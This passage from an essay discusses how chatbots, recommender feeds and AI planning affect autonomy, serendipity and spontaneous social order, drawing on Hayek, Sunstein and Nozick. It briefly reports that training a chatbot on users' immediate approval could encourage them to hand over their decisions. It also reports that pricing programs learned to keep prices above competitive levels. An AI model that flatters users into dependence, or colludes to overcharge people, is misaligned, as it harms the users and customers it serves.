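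Users also gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, but less often than average when they had acted on the chatbot's words and regretted it. A company that trained its chatbot only on immediate approval could therefore end up encouraging people to hand over their decisions. In a separate test, though, a model that Anthropic had trained to rate replies for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness neither clearly encouraged nor clearly discouraged replies with that potential. The study covered one company's product, looked at each conversation by itself and didn't separate out young users, so it can't show how several years with a companion would affect Iris.

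### Wider than the family

All this can make family life sound freer than it is. A child who learns only from her parents and a small local school gets a narrow set of ideas about what she might become, and the people who teach her often have strong views about which she should choose. An AI tutor has no stake in whether Iris becomes a vet. It could also have given Tom the kind of help that wealthy parents have always been able to hire. He could have kept up his chemistry in the evenings after violin practice, and he might now have the grades for veterinary school.

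Teenagers see some of these advantages themselves. About a quarter of those in the Pew survey said chatbots had been extremely or very helpful for schoolwork, and those who thought AI would be better than people at teaching a skill outnumbered those who thought it would be worse. Education Week reports that teenagers also tell AI companions about problems they wouldn't bring to someone close to them. This might give a boy who doubts his family's religion his first chance to say so. By Feinberg's standard of an open future, he is better off, and Habermas should agree, since the boy has gained a way to question his upbringing.

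This case is strong for tutors and for chatbots that answer what a child asks. It is weaker for products that make money by keeping her attention, because the company wants her to spend her evenings on its product, even if it has no view about her career. This concern is separate from whether feeds narrow what young people come across, since a product can show Iris a hundred careers she had never heard of and still leave her less time to pursue any of them.

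### What would show a loss of authorship

A change in what a thirteen-year-old wants proves very little by itself, since thirteen-year-olds change their minds whatever anyone does. Hours of use and satisfaction don't prove much either. Two months of clips changed what Iris wanted, yet they satisfied the wants she had at the time better than two months of drawing would have.

A better study would randomly assign teenagers to two versions of a feed or companion that differed only in the goal its makers had set, and follow them for several years. If each group came to want what its version rewarded, the makers' goals would explain part of what these teenagers wanted. Researchers could then show them how the product had shaped their wants and ask whether they still endorsed them. They could also withdraw the product for a few months to see whether the new wants faded and old ones returned. If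 many participants disowned a want after learning its history but couldn't get rid of it, that would be good evidence of reduced authorship. If they didn't mind the history and kept the want, the product's influence would look more like that of a persuasive teacher.

Comparing users with non-users would be less informative because 86% of children use AI, and the few who don't are probably unusual in other ways. University researchers can't easily run the better study alone, since the companies control the products and hold the records. Companies already assign users at random to different versions of an app, but usually to learn which one people use more.

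## Serendipity and unchosen encounters under algorithmic curation

Even if a feed never changed what Iris wants, it would still affect what she comes across. Much of that used to depend on luck. She might pick up a library book that somebody had put back on the wrong shelf, or sit on the bus next to a girl who played the bassoon. Finding something valuable that one wasn't looking for is called serendipity.

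The English writer Horace Walpole coined the word "serendipity" in a letter of January 1754. He took it from a fairy tale about three princes of Serendip, an old name for Sri Lanka, who kept making discoveries "by accidents and sagacity". In his example, a prince happens to notice that the grass has been eaten only on the left side of the road, and is sagacious enough to infer that a mule blind in its right eye has lately come the same way.

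The sociologists Robert Merton and Elinor Barber traced the word's history in *The Travels and Adventures of Serendipity*, which they finished in 1958 but didn't publish in English until 2004. Hardly anyone used the word for a century after Walpole. Book collectors took it up in the late nineteenth century and scientists in the twentieth, and some dictionaries dropped sagacity from the definition, leaving only accident. That was a pity, because an accident is often useless until somebody notices it. Alexander Fleming was presumably not the first bacteriologist to find mould on a dish, but he saw that the bacteria around it had died, and this led to penicillin.

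Serendipity differs from novelty, diversity and randomness. A new album by Iris's favourite band is novel, but finding it is not serendipitous, because she has been waiting for it for months. A playlist containing a polka, a sermon and a drum solo is diverse even if she hates all three. Randomness describes how an item was picked, and most things picked at random are no use to anyone.

### Counting happy accidents

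A recommender system is a program that picks songs, films or posts for people. To test whether one produces serendipity, engineers need something they can count. According to *Limits to Surprise in Recommender Systems* (2018), they usually cite a definition of a serendipitous recommendation as one that helps someone find a surprisingly interesting item they might not have discovered otherwise. There is little agreement beyond that. *Topic-Level Bayesian Surprise and Serendipity for Recommender Systems* (2023) mentions a team that examined eight different definitions.

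One common way to measure serendipity is to compare the recommender with a simple baseline, such as a system that suggests whatever is most popular. An item counts if the user finds it useful and the baseline would not have suggested it. The score is the share of recommended items that count. Suppose a service recommends ten films to Iris's father. Six are also on the baseline's list, so they can't count even if he enjoys them. He likes one of the other four, so the score is 1/10, or 0.1. If he also likes five of the six popular films, he has liked six of the ten recommendations, but the score is still 0.1.

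Vente, Peirsman and colleagues (2026) object in *SPADE* that this score depends heavily on the baseline. If he watches almost nothing but westerns and the film he liked was an obscure one, a popularity list would miss it and the film would count. A baseline that suggested more of what he already watches would probably include it, and the score would fall to zero.

The check on usefulness also matters. Vente and colleagues tested five programs on five datasets, using a version of the measure that counts every item missing from the popularity list, whether or not anybody liked it. A program that picked items at random scored highest on all five datasets. By that rule, Iris's father's list would score 0.4, and ten films picked at random from a huge catalogue would score nearly 1.

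One proposed measure of serendipity scores a recommendation program only on suggested items that appear in a part of the user's records the program hasn't seen. An item earns more credit the further it lies from the items that best combine popularity with similarity to the user's history. One user, for example, watched mostly dramas, crime films and thrillers, but had also watched *Retroactive*, a little-known science-fiction film from 1997. A program that recommended it to him would get a high score.

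Random lists do badly on this measure, as they should. But in the published results, the measure ranks the five programs in the same order as a standard measure of accuracy on every dataset, so it isn't clear how much it adds. It also counts only things that people came across anyway, whereas serendipity was supposed to include things they might never have found. If Iris's father would have loved an Iranian film that he never heard of, recommending it counts as a mistake. Researchers could ask people instead, but *Can Large Language Models Assess Serendipity in Recommender Systems?* (2024) identifies only one public dataset with that kind of feedback.

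### Why predicted clicks miss them

Many feeds estimate how likely the user is to click on each item and show the items with the highest estimates. The estimates come from what she and people like her have clicked on before. An unfamiliar kind of item tends to get a low estimate, so the feed doesn't show it and never collects the evidence that would correct the estimate.

Suppose a music service will play Iris 100 songs this month. She likes 30% of the songs it plays from genres she knows. Of ten genres she has never heard, she would like every song in one and none in the other nine, but the service has no data on which one it is. An unfamiliar song therefore has a 10% chance of pleasing her, against 30% for a familiar one. If the service always plays the song she is most likely to enjoy, it sticks to familiar genres and gets about 30 likes. If it first plays one song from each new genre,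 it gets one like from those ten songs, two fewer than it could have expected from familiar ones. But that like identifies the genre she enjoys, and playing the remaining 90 songs from it gets another 90 likes.

Engineers call this exploration. Nobody's tastes are this tidy, and services usually explore only a little at a time. Another approach adds a serendipity term to the program's score. Suppose film A has a 30% chance of a click and a surprise rating of 0.1, while film B has a 20% chance and a rating of 0.8. The program picks A if it counts only clicks. If it adds 0.2 times the surprise rating, A scores 0.32 and B scores 0.36, so it picks B. Later clicks can make up for those lost to exploration, but a serendipity term may give up some clicks for surprise, and somebody at the company has to decide how many. *From Passive Feeds to Guided Discovery* (2026) points out that users don't see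 any of these adjustments and have no say in them.

### Do feeds and chatbots narrow things?

The activist Eli Pariser popularized the worry that personalization narrows what people see, an effect he called the filter bubble. *From Passive Feeds to Guided Discovery* treats his thesis as well supported, but the evidence looks more mixed. A 2014 study it cites, by Tien Nguyen and colleagues, followed users of the film site MovieLens. The films the site recommended became slightly less varied over time, but the narrowing was weaker among users who took the recommendations.

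*PersonaAct* (2026) reports larger effects on Bilibili, a Chinese video site. The study used software agents to imitate users with new accounts and counted the categories in each run of 50 recommended videos. After 800 interactions, variety had fallen by 20% for one simulated user and by 40% for another. Two simulated users is a small sample, though. Personalization is also meant to narrow recommendations somewhat, and a new account gets a wide mix only because the company knows nothing about its owner yet.

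A feed can also narrow what each person sees while making people more different from one another. *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (2020), by David Holtz and colleagues, describes a Spotify experiment in which some users got personalized podcast recommendations and others got podcasts popular with people like them. Personalization increased podcast listening by about 29%. It reduced the variety in each person's listening by about 12% but increased the variety across all users by about 6%.

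Chatbots seem to have nearly the opposite effect, because they offer many people similar ideas. In *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026), native and non-native speakers of English wrote creative metaphors. Some worked alone, some started from ideas from an AI model, and some had the model refine their own ideas. Those who started from AI ideas produced a less varied pool of metaphors, and the extra variety non-native speakers otherwise contributed was no longer detectable. The variety remained when the model refined the writers' own ideas. The researchers also told AI models to imitate the participants, using their real backgrounds, and every simulated pool was less varied than every human one.

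But AI ideas also raised the ratings of the individual writers' work. A student applying to college might therefore benefit from asking a chatbot for a topic, but if every applicant did this, admissions officers would read many similar essays. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) describes an earlier comparison of 2,200 college admissions essays, in which each additional human essay contributed more new ideas than each additional essay by GPT-4.

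Giving people more control over a feed doesn't reliably make it more varied. Liu, Shivaram and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Empowering Users with Greater System Control Affect News Filter Bubbles?*, built a news recommender that showed users the political leanings it had inferred and let them change its settings. This helped people realize they were in a bubble. Many then moved the setting from one extreme to the centre, but the articles they saw became less politically diverse. A setting that runs from left to right lets people choose moderate articles, but gives them no way to ask for articles from both sides.

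### Scientists in random rooms

Boudreau, Brady and colleagues describe in *A Field Experiment on Search Costs and the Formation of Scientific Collaborations* how Harvard Medical School arranged for scientists to meet at random. In early 2012, researchers who wanted a grant for work on medical imaging had to attend one of three evening events. The organizers randomly assigned the 402 participants to rooms of about 30 to 40 people, where they spent 90 minutes discussing one another's posters. Afterwards everyone received a booklet with all the posters and contact details, so people from different rooms could still contact each other.

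Among pairs who attended on the same evening but in different rooms, 0.16% went on to apply for a grant together. Among pairs in the same room, 0.28% did, an increase of 75%. Only nineteen same-room pairs applied together. If the rooms had made no difference, the expected number would have been about eleven, so the meetings produced perhaps eight extra joint applications. Boudreau and colleagues' main estimate is statistically significant only at the 10% level, so the result could be partly luck.

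The encounters were also less random than they sound, since the organizers had invited people from one university with an interest in the same technology. Among them, the effect was especially strong for pairs in the same clinical area. In *Engineering serendipity*, Lane, Ganguli and colleagues (2021) studied 15,817 pairs of scientists over the six years after a medical research symposium. Pairs who interacted wrote 1.2 more papers together when they had some overlapping interests. But scientists from the same field cited each other between three and seven times less, possibly because they saw each other as competitors.

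If partial overlap helps, a program that chose the pairs might do better than assigning rooms at random. But choosing well requires knowing what makes a good pair, and Boudreau and colleagues list factors that are hard to observe, such as personal chemistry. This is a good practical reason to leave some meetings to chance, but it gets weaker as prediction improves. Someone who thinks chance meetings are valuable in themselves needs a different argument.

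### Sunstein and the encounters nobody chose

Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar at Harvard, has argued since *Republic.com* (2001) that a democracy depends on people coming across things they didn't choose and may not like. Harvard Magazine's *The Internet* reports his view that citizens also need shared experiences to unite them despite their differences. He thinks that parks and sidewalks provide an "architecture of serendipity", and that newspapers and broadcasters once served a similar purpose. Someone who opened a paper for the football results might also see a headline about a famine.

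Sunstein argues, roughly, that citizens who govern themselves together need some idea of what other citizens think and put up with. If people mainly choose company and news they already agree with, they won't get this, and they may become more extreme. He concludes that a society needs places that put other people and topics in front of them. To support the claim that like-minded groups can become more extreme, he cites the votes of American judges. The gap between Democratic and Republican appointees was 10% on mixed panels, but 30% when the same party had appointed everyone on the panel.

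The figures are striking, but a mixed panel is very different from a feed. A judge has to listen to her colleagues, answer them and decide the case with them, whereas Iris can scroll past a post in half a second. In a 2018 experiment, Christopher Bail and colleagues paid American Twitter users to follow an account that reposted messages from the other political side. After a month, the Republicans had become more conservative, while the Democrats had not changed significantly. Merely showing people opposing views may therefore do little good, or even some harm.

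Critics also doubt that life was ever as mixed as Sunstein suggests. In *Social Media Is Corroding Our Democracy*, a review of his later book *#Republic*, Polimedio (2017) writes that it is hard to say how often these chance encounters happen, since like-minded Americans increasingly live near one another. Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro found in 2011 that Americans' online news was more politically segregated than most of their offline news, but much less so than their contact with neighbours, colleagues and family. House prices along a bus route narrow down a good deal who rides it, although, as Manila Bulletin's *Why cities must make room for serendipity* (2026) points out, nobody can fully predict who will sit beside them.

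The critics are probably right about the past. A boy in a small town in 1950, with one newspaper and one church, may have met fewer unfamiliar ideas than Iris does in a week. This makes it harder to blame the internet, but Sunstein could still be right about what citizens need, since earlier citizens may have lacked it too. The boy did at least share his newspaper with the rest of the town, while Iris's classmates may see nothing that she sees.

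### The feed without a profile

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms to offer users at least one version of each recommender system that is not based on profiling. Profiling here means using data about a person's behaviour to decide what to show her. Amazon tried to have this obligation annulled in the EU General Court and lost (*Amazon EU Sarl v Commission*, 2025).

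Even when platforms offer the option, people may struggle to find it. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, complained that YouTube makes its version counter-intuitive and difficult to access. In May 2026 the Irish media regulator opened two investigations into whether Facebook and Instagram steer users away from theirs (Coimisiún na Meán, *Two investigations commenced into Meta, in respect of Facebook & Instagram*, 2026). Regulators have also challenged the personalized feed itself. Khaleej Times' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' design of For You feed* (2026) reports a preliminary finding that TikTok keeps showing people more of whatever they have engaged with, even when they say they don't like it. The European Commission suggested, among other things, that TikTok stop using viewing time to choose videos. TikTok called the findings fundamentally inaccurate (Boston 25 News,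 *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules*).

A feed without profiling might show posts chronologically or show the most popular ones. Neither is designed to surprise anyone, and engineers use lists like the most popular videos as a baseline to define what isn't serendipitous. A feed of the most popular posts could still meet Sunstein's other requirement, because everyone who used it would see much the same thing.

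The best evidence on such feeds comes from an experiment that Andrew Guess and colleagues ran with Meta during the 2020 American election and published in 2023. For three months, some Facebook and Instagram users saw posts in chronological order. On Facebook, they saw more from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences, which Sunstein would welcome. But they also saw more untrustworthy content on both platforms. They spent much less time on the platforms, and their political attitudes didn't change significantly. The main reason to offer the option is therefore to let people decide whether a company should predict what they will like.

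### When the surprise is arranged

Vente and colleagues openly say that this engineering aims to make the user feel she has made a lucky discovery, although the item was "purposefully selected by the algorithm". If we count the company as having chosen it, the item is only relatively unbidden. Whether that matters depends on what the surprise was good for.

Whether an algorithm led to an ordinary discovery matters very little. If a video leads Iris to the bassoon and she plays it happily for forty years, the music is no worse because a program predicted that she might like it. She may have needed less of the sagacity that Walpole considered part of serendipity, since the program selected the video for her, and she gets less practice at finding things for herself. A recommender can also suggest only what is already in its catalogue, so it can replace a lucky find in a record shop much more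 easily than an accident like Fleming's contaminated dish, which led to something not yet known.

Algorithmic curation weakens shared experience because it tailors what each person sees, not because it plans it. Neighbours talk in the street during a power cut partly because the same thing has happened to all of them. Even a delightful surprise can't do this if it was picked for Iris alone. But television schedulers planned shared evenings for decades, and nobody thought the planning spoiled them. A service could likewise show everyone in Iris's town the same odd film on the same night, though it would get fewer clicks. A power cut would still have one advantage over the film, since nobody would have to wonder about the motives behind it.

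The feeling of being found by something is more fragile. People say that a book found them, or that they and a partner were meant to meet. Suppose a couple like to tell how they happened to sit together on a train, and then learn that a dating company had predicted they would get on and arranged their seats. Their marriage is as good as before, but their story about how they met turns out to be false. If a friend had arranged the seats, they might be touched, because the friend cared about them, and the meeting would be something like a gift. The company, by contrast, was doing what its customers or advertisers paid for.

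The couple could have been glad that something so good had happened without anyone arranging it, even if they saw no purpose behind their meeting on the train. People can also learn about the world from what they find by chance. A man who comes across a wonderful book in a junk shop has some reason to think other junk shops have wonderful books too, and may start looking. If an app sent him there because it predicted he would buy the book, he has mostly learned that the company has good data on him.

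## Planned and spontaneous social order

The dating company arranged one meeting between two people, but most larger patterns in a society have had no organizer. Nobody decided that English should lose most of its case endings, or where the footpath across a field should run. The first person across walks through long grass, the next follows because the grass is already flat, and after a few years there is a path. A spontaneous order is a social pattern like this, which results from many people's actions but which nobody designed. Like a traffic jam, it is absolutely unbidden, even though people's choices produce every part of it.

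The Scottish philosopher Adam Ferguson gave the idea of spontaneous order its best-known wording in *An Essay on the History of Civil Society* (1767). He wrote that nations stumble on institutions that are "the result of human action, but not the execution of any human design." The Austrian-born economist Friedrich Hayek used this idea to argue against central planning. His argument depends on how little any planner can know, so AI is a more direct threat to it than to anything in Sandel or Habermas.

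### What prices carry

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Hayek (1945) points out that much useful knowledge concerns particular times and places. A shipper knows which steamer will leave half empty, and an estate agent knows which flat is about to come free. This knowledge soon goes out of date, and officials lose much of it when they turn it into statistics, because they have to group things that differ in location or quality. Some of it is tacit, meaning the person who has it can't put it into words. A foreman may hear that a machine is about to fail without being able to say what he heard.

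Prices let people act on facts they don't know. If a tin mine closes, tin becomes more expensive, so canning firms use less of it and some switch to aluminium, which then becomes more expensive too. Hardly any of these people need to know about the mine, and they would do the same if tin had become more expensive because somebody had found a new use for it. Hayek calls the price system a "marvel", and thinks we would rank it among the greatest triumphs of the human mind if somebody had designed it.

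Hayek argued in a 1968 lecture, *Competition as a Discovery Procedure*, that some of the knowledge a planner would need doesn't exist until people act. A baker doesn't know what her neighbours would pay for rye bread, and neither do they until they see it in her window with a price on it. She may not know how cheaply she can bake it until a rival opens across the road. A planner can't collect these facts from her, however honest she is, because she doesn't have them yet.

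Hayek saw this as a reason for humility. *The Ethical Knowledge Gap* (2026) quotes his 1988 remark that the task of economics is to show people "how little they really know about what they imagine they can design."

### Omniscient men

Hayek acknowledged that his argument depends on human ignorance. In his 1945 essay, he wrote that if we had all the relevant information, finding the best use of our resources would be a problem "purely one of logic". He went further in *The Constitution of Liberty* (1960), writing that if there were omniscient men, who knew even our future wants, "there would be little case for liberty." He valued freedom because it leaves room for what nobody can foresee, and he thought civilization depends on "a maximum of opportunity for accidents to happen."

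He therefore values accidents for the discoveries they lead to, the same practical reason for leaving things to chance that applied to the scientists in random rooms. If AI systems came to know far more than any ministry ever has, this argument for liberty would weaken accordingly.

Knowing far more is still far from knowing everything, and future wants are much harder to know than stocks of tin. A system can predict what people want quite well if it shapes those wants. For example, an app that turns its users into fans of celebrity gossip can safely stock up on gossip. Such a system might meet Hayek's condition, but only by making people easier to know, and it is hard to believe he meant to concede this.

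*A Formalization of Austrian Economics. Praxeological Foundations* (2026) tries to establish a permanent limit on planners. It claims that no algorithm on a physical machine can decide, for every economy and every policy goal, whether some allocation would achieve the goal. Like Hayek, it makes an exception for an omniscient observer. The result limits planners less than it seems to, because they need to plan only one economy. Similarly, programmers often know that their own program will stop running, even though no program can determine this for every possible program.

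### Mises, Lange and the computer

Hayek joined a debate that another Austrian, Ludwig von Mises, had started in 1920. Mises argued that if the state owns every factory and machine, nobody buys or sells them, so they have no market prices. Without those prices, an engineer could tell that a bridge would stand up in either steel or concrete, but not which would cost everyone else less. Oskar Lange, a Polish economist, replied in the 1930s that a planning board could set its own prices, raising them when goods ran short and lowering them when goods piled up.

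Fernández Salguero (2026), in *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning*, observes that the debate already had the structure of an algorithm, with a rule that updates a list of prices. Lange made the comparison explicit in "The Computer and the Market", published in 1967, two years after he died. He said he would now answer Hayek by putting the equations on a computer, which would solve them in less than a second, and he called the market a computing device of the pre-electronic age. He allowed that some problems would be too big for any computer and that planners would have to leave those to the market. But a faster computer doesn't answer Hayek's question about how the facts get into the equations.

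Paul Cockshott, a computer scientist, and Allin Cottrell, an economist, worked out a more detailed scheme in *Towards a New Socialism* (1993). It relies on a table showing how much of each product is needed to make each of the others. Suppose making a tonne of steel takes half a tonne of coal, making a tonne of coal takes a tenth of a tonne of steel, and people want 95 tonnes of steel for their own use. That requires 47.5 tonnes of coal, which requires another 4.75 tonnes of steel, which requires another 2.375 tonnes of coal. The additions keep shrinking, and the totals settle at 100 tonnes of steel and 50 of coal. Most products have few direct ingredients, so a computer can do this calculation for millions of them.

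However, this only makes a plan balance. It doesn't show whether people would rather have less steel and more housing, or whether a mill should make its steel some other way. Finding the best of the plans that balance takes much more work.

### Thirty billion times the work

In *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You* (2012), the statistician Cosma Shalizi estimated how quickly the computation needed to plan an economy grows with the size of the problem. He considers linear programming, which finds the largest weighted total of outputs that the available resources allow. With *n* quantities to choose, *m* constraints, and an answer required to be within ε of the best one, the fastest guaranteed methods he knew of take a number of steps proportional to (*m* + *n*)<sup>3/2</sup> × *n*<sup>2</sup> × log(1/ε). If *m* grows in proportion to *n*, the work grows as *n*<sup>3.5</sup>, so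 a problem a thousand times larger takes 1,000<sup>3.5</sup>, or about 3 × 10<sup>10</sup>, times as long.

The Soviet Union made about 12 million different products in 1983. In 2012 a desktop computer could solve a planning problem of that size in a few minutes, and Shalizi generously assumes one second. But a winter coat in Smolensk is no use to somebody in Moscow, so the plan must count coats in the two cities as different goods. With a thousand places there are 12 billion quantities, and the computer needs about a thousand years. Accepting a rougher plan barely helps, because the number of steps depends only on the logarithm of the permitted error, ε. Calculating only the best prices and letting people trade at them doesn't help either, because as far as anyone knew this was just as hard.

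Shalizi didn't claim that planning would be impossible forever, and better methods have appeared since. In 2019 Michael Cohen, Yin Tat Lee and Zhao Song published one whose running time grows roughly as *n*<sup>2.37</sup>. A problem a thousand times larger would take about 13 million times as long, which would reduce Shalizi's thousand years to five months. Their method is theoretical and too cumbersome for real planning, but it shows that arguments from computing time can quickly become outdated.

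His other objections don't depend on speed. Factory managers lie to planners about what they can produce. Somebody also has to decide how many towels a nappy is worth, and do the same for millions of other goods. Citizens could vote on a summary of the plan, but officials would have to fill in the details, and those details involve values as much as the summary does.

### Planning with AI

Companies can now record much of the knowledge that Hayek expected to stay with the person on the spot. In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) give the example of a shopkeeper who knows that a customer is loyal to peppermint ice cream. Machine learning systems at Walmart's headquarters can learn this from its sales records. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig argue that AI favours central control because it makes local knowledge easier to copy and lets head offices process more of it.

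Their model is about who should own the premises when a headquarters works with two local managers, for instance of cafés. Contracts can't cover every kind of effort, so people try harder when ownership gives them more to gain. If a manager's effort adds one unit of value when she and headquarters run her café, it adds λ units when both cafés are run jointly, while on her own she could get only a fraction α of a unit. Under the model's rule for dividing the profits, the part of her reward that depends on ownership is λ/6 if headquarters owns everything and 1/6 + α/2 if she owns her café. Central ownership therefore gives her the stronger incentive when λ is greater than 1 + 3α. It also gives headquarters a stronger incentive, so it is then better overall. For example, if she could get a fifth of the value alone, joint control would have to raise the return on her effort by more than 60% for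 central ownership to give her the stronger incentive.

The result changes if only the manager knows what the neighbourhood likes to eat. Headquarters cannot use the café without her, so owning it gives headquarters no added incentive, and she should own it herself. This is a simple version of Hayek's argument. Once AI can copy her knowledge, the first calculation applies and central ownership may be better. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect larger firms and less local autonomy, and say the early evidence mostly fits this prediction. They also warn that people may invest less in their own skills.

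That warning matters for knowledge that exists only because people act. A central system can copy what the baker has learned, but if copying removes her reason to experiment, she will produce less new knowledge for it to copy. Daron Acemoglu and co-authors reach a similar conclusion in a February 2026 theoretical working paper. According to joseluischavezcalva's blog post *Knowledge Collapse*, their model implies that moderately accurate AI helps people, but very accurate AI can leave them with too little reason to produce knowledge at all.

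The most favourable result for planning comes from Fernández Salguero, who simulated economies with 150 sectors. His computational planner beat two simulated markets in all fifteen of the main test economies, with an average loss of about 0.10, against 0.27 for the better market. But he gives good reasons not to conclude much from this. The planner had access to the table showing which products are used to make which others, while the firms didn't. In a typical simulated economy, about 41% of sectors had no firms, and the program fixed the planner's violations of people's rights at zero.

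In *A Collectivist, Economic Perspective on AI* (2025), the Berkeley computer scientist Michael Jordan doubts that a single mind is the right model for AI. He prefers a market, because knowledge is often local and fleeting and because people have reasons to hide what they know. More data doesn't remove that second problem, but a well-designed contract can. Suppose a buyer tests new products, and a bad one passes 5% of the time and a good one 80%. If a supplier must pay 10 for a test and earns 100 for a pass, she can expect to lose 5 on a bad product and gain 70 on a good one. She will submit only products she believes in, so her choice gives the buyer information he couldn't have got from any amount of past data.

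This is a convincing reason to keep bargaining with people who have secrets, though it is only partly a defence of spontaneous order. Jordan expects the new markets to grow mostly from the bottom up but wants engineers to design their rules.

AI could also make markets worse at what Hayek valued them for, which is using knowledge scattered among many people. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, consider programs that shop on people's behalf. Independent mistakes by these programs would roughly cancel out across a large market, but if millions of households use copies of one program that overrates a brand, the brand's price will rise even though nobody wants it more. They also describe a model by Annie Liang in which people look for partners by sending out AI copies of themselves. When enough traits matter, a person does better by meeting two people herself than by having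 even a slightly inaccurate copy search an unlimited number.

There may be more ways to organize a society than markets and central planning. Gurney (2026), in *Beyond Named Mechanisms*, argues that auctions and prices suit agents who have private minds and must learn their skills, and that engineered agents need not have these limits. Untried institutions might suit them better. Order can also arise among the agents themselves. In the simulations in *AI Agent Economics* (2026), AI agents that needed energy to keep running began to exchange resources and temporarily support one another without being given economic instructions. They may still have been imitating humans, since language models learn from much human writing about trade.

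Therefore, Hayek's argument is weaker for stock control and delivery routes than it once was, but it remains fairly strong for new products and for anything people would rather not reveal. Because it holds only where machines still lack the relevant information, it can't support much confidence about an optimized future.

### Design and filter devices

In the last part of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick offers a different reason for leaving a society unplanned. He distinguishes design devices, which produce something from a description of it, from filter devices, which start with many candidates and discard the ones that fail. His utopia is a framework that works as a filter. Anyone may found a community and invite others to join, anyone may leave, and communities that can't keep their members die out. He asks the reader to imagine cavemen working out the best possible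 society for all time, and then asks whether our reasons for smiling at them also apply to us.

Part of Nozick's argument is the same as Hayek's, that planners don't know enough. Nozick jokes that evolution is the method a modest deity would choose if he didn't know exactly what creature he wanted, so a deity who did know could skip it. But Nozick also thinks people differ too much for one kind of society to suit them all. This seems true however much a planner knows, although one who knew enough could design a different community for each person.

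Suppose Ruth will try a commune and then a monastery before settling happily in a fishing village at forty. A system that predicted this could send her to the village at twenty and save her two disappointments. It might be wrong about what she would like at twenty, since she may come to like the village partly because she has tried the commune. If it is right, the main thing she loses is her choice, and she could keep that if the system only advised her to visit the village. So when knowledge is plentiful, Nozick's case supports letting people choose and leave, but it doesn't require the outcome to be unforeseen.

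### Nobody in command

Hayek understood freedom as not being subject to somebody else's arbitrary will. When the price of tin rises, a tinsmith loses money, but nobody has given him an order and there is nobody he has to please. The price rise is like a tree that has fallen across his road. If a planning system cut his ration of tin, whoever controlled the system could have done it to punish him. More knowledge doesn't remove this worry, because a planner who knew everything about the tinsmith would have far more power over him. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also warn that centralized economic power can lead to centralized political power. This seems to be the argument for spontaneous order that AI weakens least.

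The market is a weaker example of unplanned order than it seems, because an economy that nobody directs as a whole can still contain many people who direct others. Shalizi borrows an image from the economist Herbert Simon, who imagined a visitor from Mars viewing Earth through a telescope that shows firms in green and market transactions in red. The visitor would see mostly green, since most people work under bosses in organizations. Markets also respond only to needs that someone can pay to meet. Shalizi concludes that a pure market makes the whims of the rich matter more than the needs of the poor, and that this too is a choice of values.

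AI might make firms larger. Firms are limited in size partly because people communicate slowly and dislike work, and Hadfield and Koh point out that AI agents need not have either problem. They describe a model in which an economy of many specialized firms suddenly becomes one of a few giant firms. A market could then turn into something close to central planning without anyone voting for it.

When nobody plans a social order, there may also be nobody to hold responsible for it. Hadfield and Koh report experiments in which pricing programs learned to keep prices above the competitive level, and there is similar evidence from German petrol stations. Drivers there pay more, though it may be that nobody agreed to overcharge them.

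No market is entirely spontaneous, either. People wrote the laws of property and contract, and someone will have to decide who is liable for what an AI agent buys. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) proposes that people design "steerable agent markets" that serve human flourishing. That is sensible, but it gives whoever steers the market partial control over it. The tinsmith is freer under a parliament that writes general rules than under a ministry that sets his ration, and a steerable market could resemble either.

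### Slums and segregation

Spontaneous orders can be terrible. A slum grows without a plan as one family after another builds the best shelter it can afford on land without drains. In *Dynamic Models of Segregation* (1971), the American economist Thomas Schelling showed how neighbourhoods could divide by race even if nobody wanted them to. He placed two kinds of counters on a board and moved any that had too few of their own kind nearby. Even when only about a third of a counter's neighbours had to match it, the board usually ended up far more segregated than the rule required.

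Defenders of spontaneous order can answer that much real segregation was planned. American officials marked Black districts as bad risks for mortgages, and developers wrote clauses into deeds that barred Black buyers. Governments have also built some grim housing estates. This is a fair reply about American cities, but Schelling's board shows that segregation can arise without officials planning it. It also shows that people can produce a result hardly any of them would have chosen, which is awkward for anyone who thinks a spontaneous order reflects what people want.

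Hayek complained that critics wrongly attributed to him the view that whatever grows spontaneously is best, and he said that people were still far from making the best use of the price system. But once he admits this, we have to judge each spontaneous order by how it works. We can, for example, add drains to a slum and still leave the price of tin to the market.

### Where Hayek and Sandel part

Hayek and Sandel both distrust the ambition to control everything, and both think people take too much credit for what they achieve. For Hayek, a successful merchant relies on the knowledge of thousands of strangers and on institutions that nobody invented. Sandel would add that she relies on talents she didn't earn. Although Sandel is a persistent critic of markets, he and Hayek agree that market rewards don't measure moral merit. Sandel concludes that citizens should debate what the successful owe,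 while Hayek thought that trying to match incomes to what people deserve would destroy freedom.

But Hayek and Sandel want humility for different reasons. Hayek thinks planners should be humble because they know so little, so a planner who knew enough would have no reason to be humble. Sandel thinks parents should be humble even if a clinic can predict exactly how their daughter will turn out. His argument could therefore supply a reason for restraint when planners know enough that Hayek's no longer applies. Hayek, in turn, can explain what the unbidden is good for in an economy, which Sandel never really does.

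Hayek and Sandel disagree completely about what individuals do with their freedom. In a footnote to *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick imagines a "genetic supermarket" where parents order the traits they want, within certain moral limits. He praises it because it involves "no centralized decision fixing the future human type(s)". The next generation would be a spontaneous order made up of designed children. Hayek's argument gives no reason to object unless the supermarket turns out badly, whereas Sandel would object to parents ordering traits even if it turned out well.

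Something like this has already happened with sex selection. In parts of India and China, many couples used ultrasound and abortion to have sons, and their combined choices produced a generation with millions too few girls, which nobody had planned and few people wanted. Both countries have banned doctors from telling parents the sex of a fetus for this purpose. Restoring a little of the unbidden to family life required government action.

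## Lotteries and other ways of keeping chance on purpose

India and China tried to keep some chance in family life by banning sex selection. Institutions can also add chance directly by drawing lots, as some already do to allocate school places, research grants and seats in political assemblies. Randomness deliberately built into a procedure or a society is called designed chance. If an optimized future would leave too little to luck, a government could easily order its AI systems to make occasional decisions at random, but whether this would solve the problem depends on why the luck was valuable.

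### Why people draw lots

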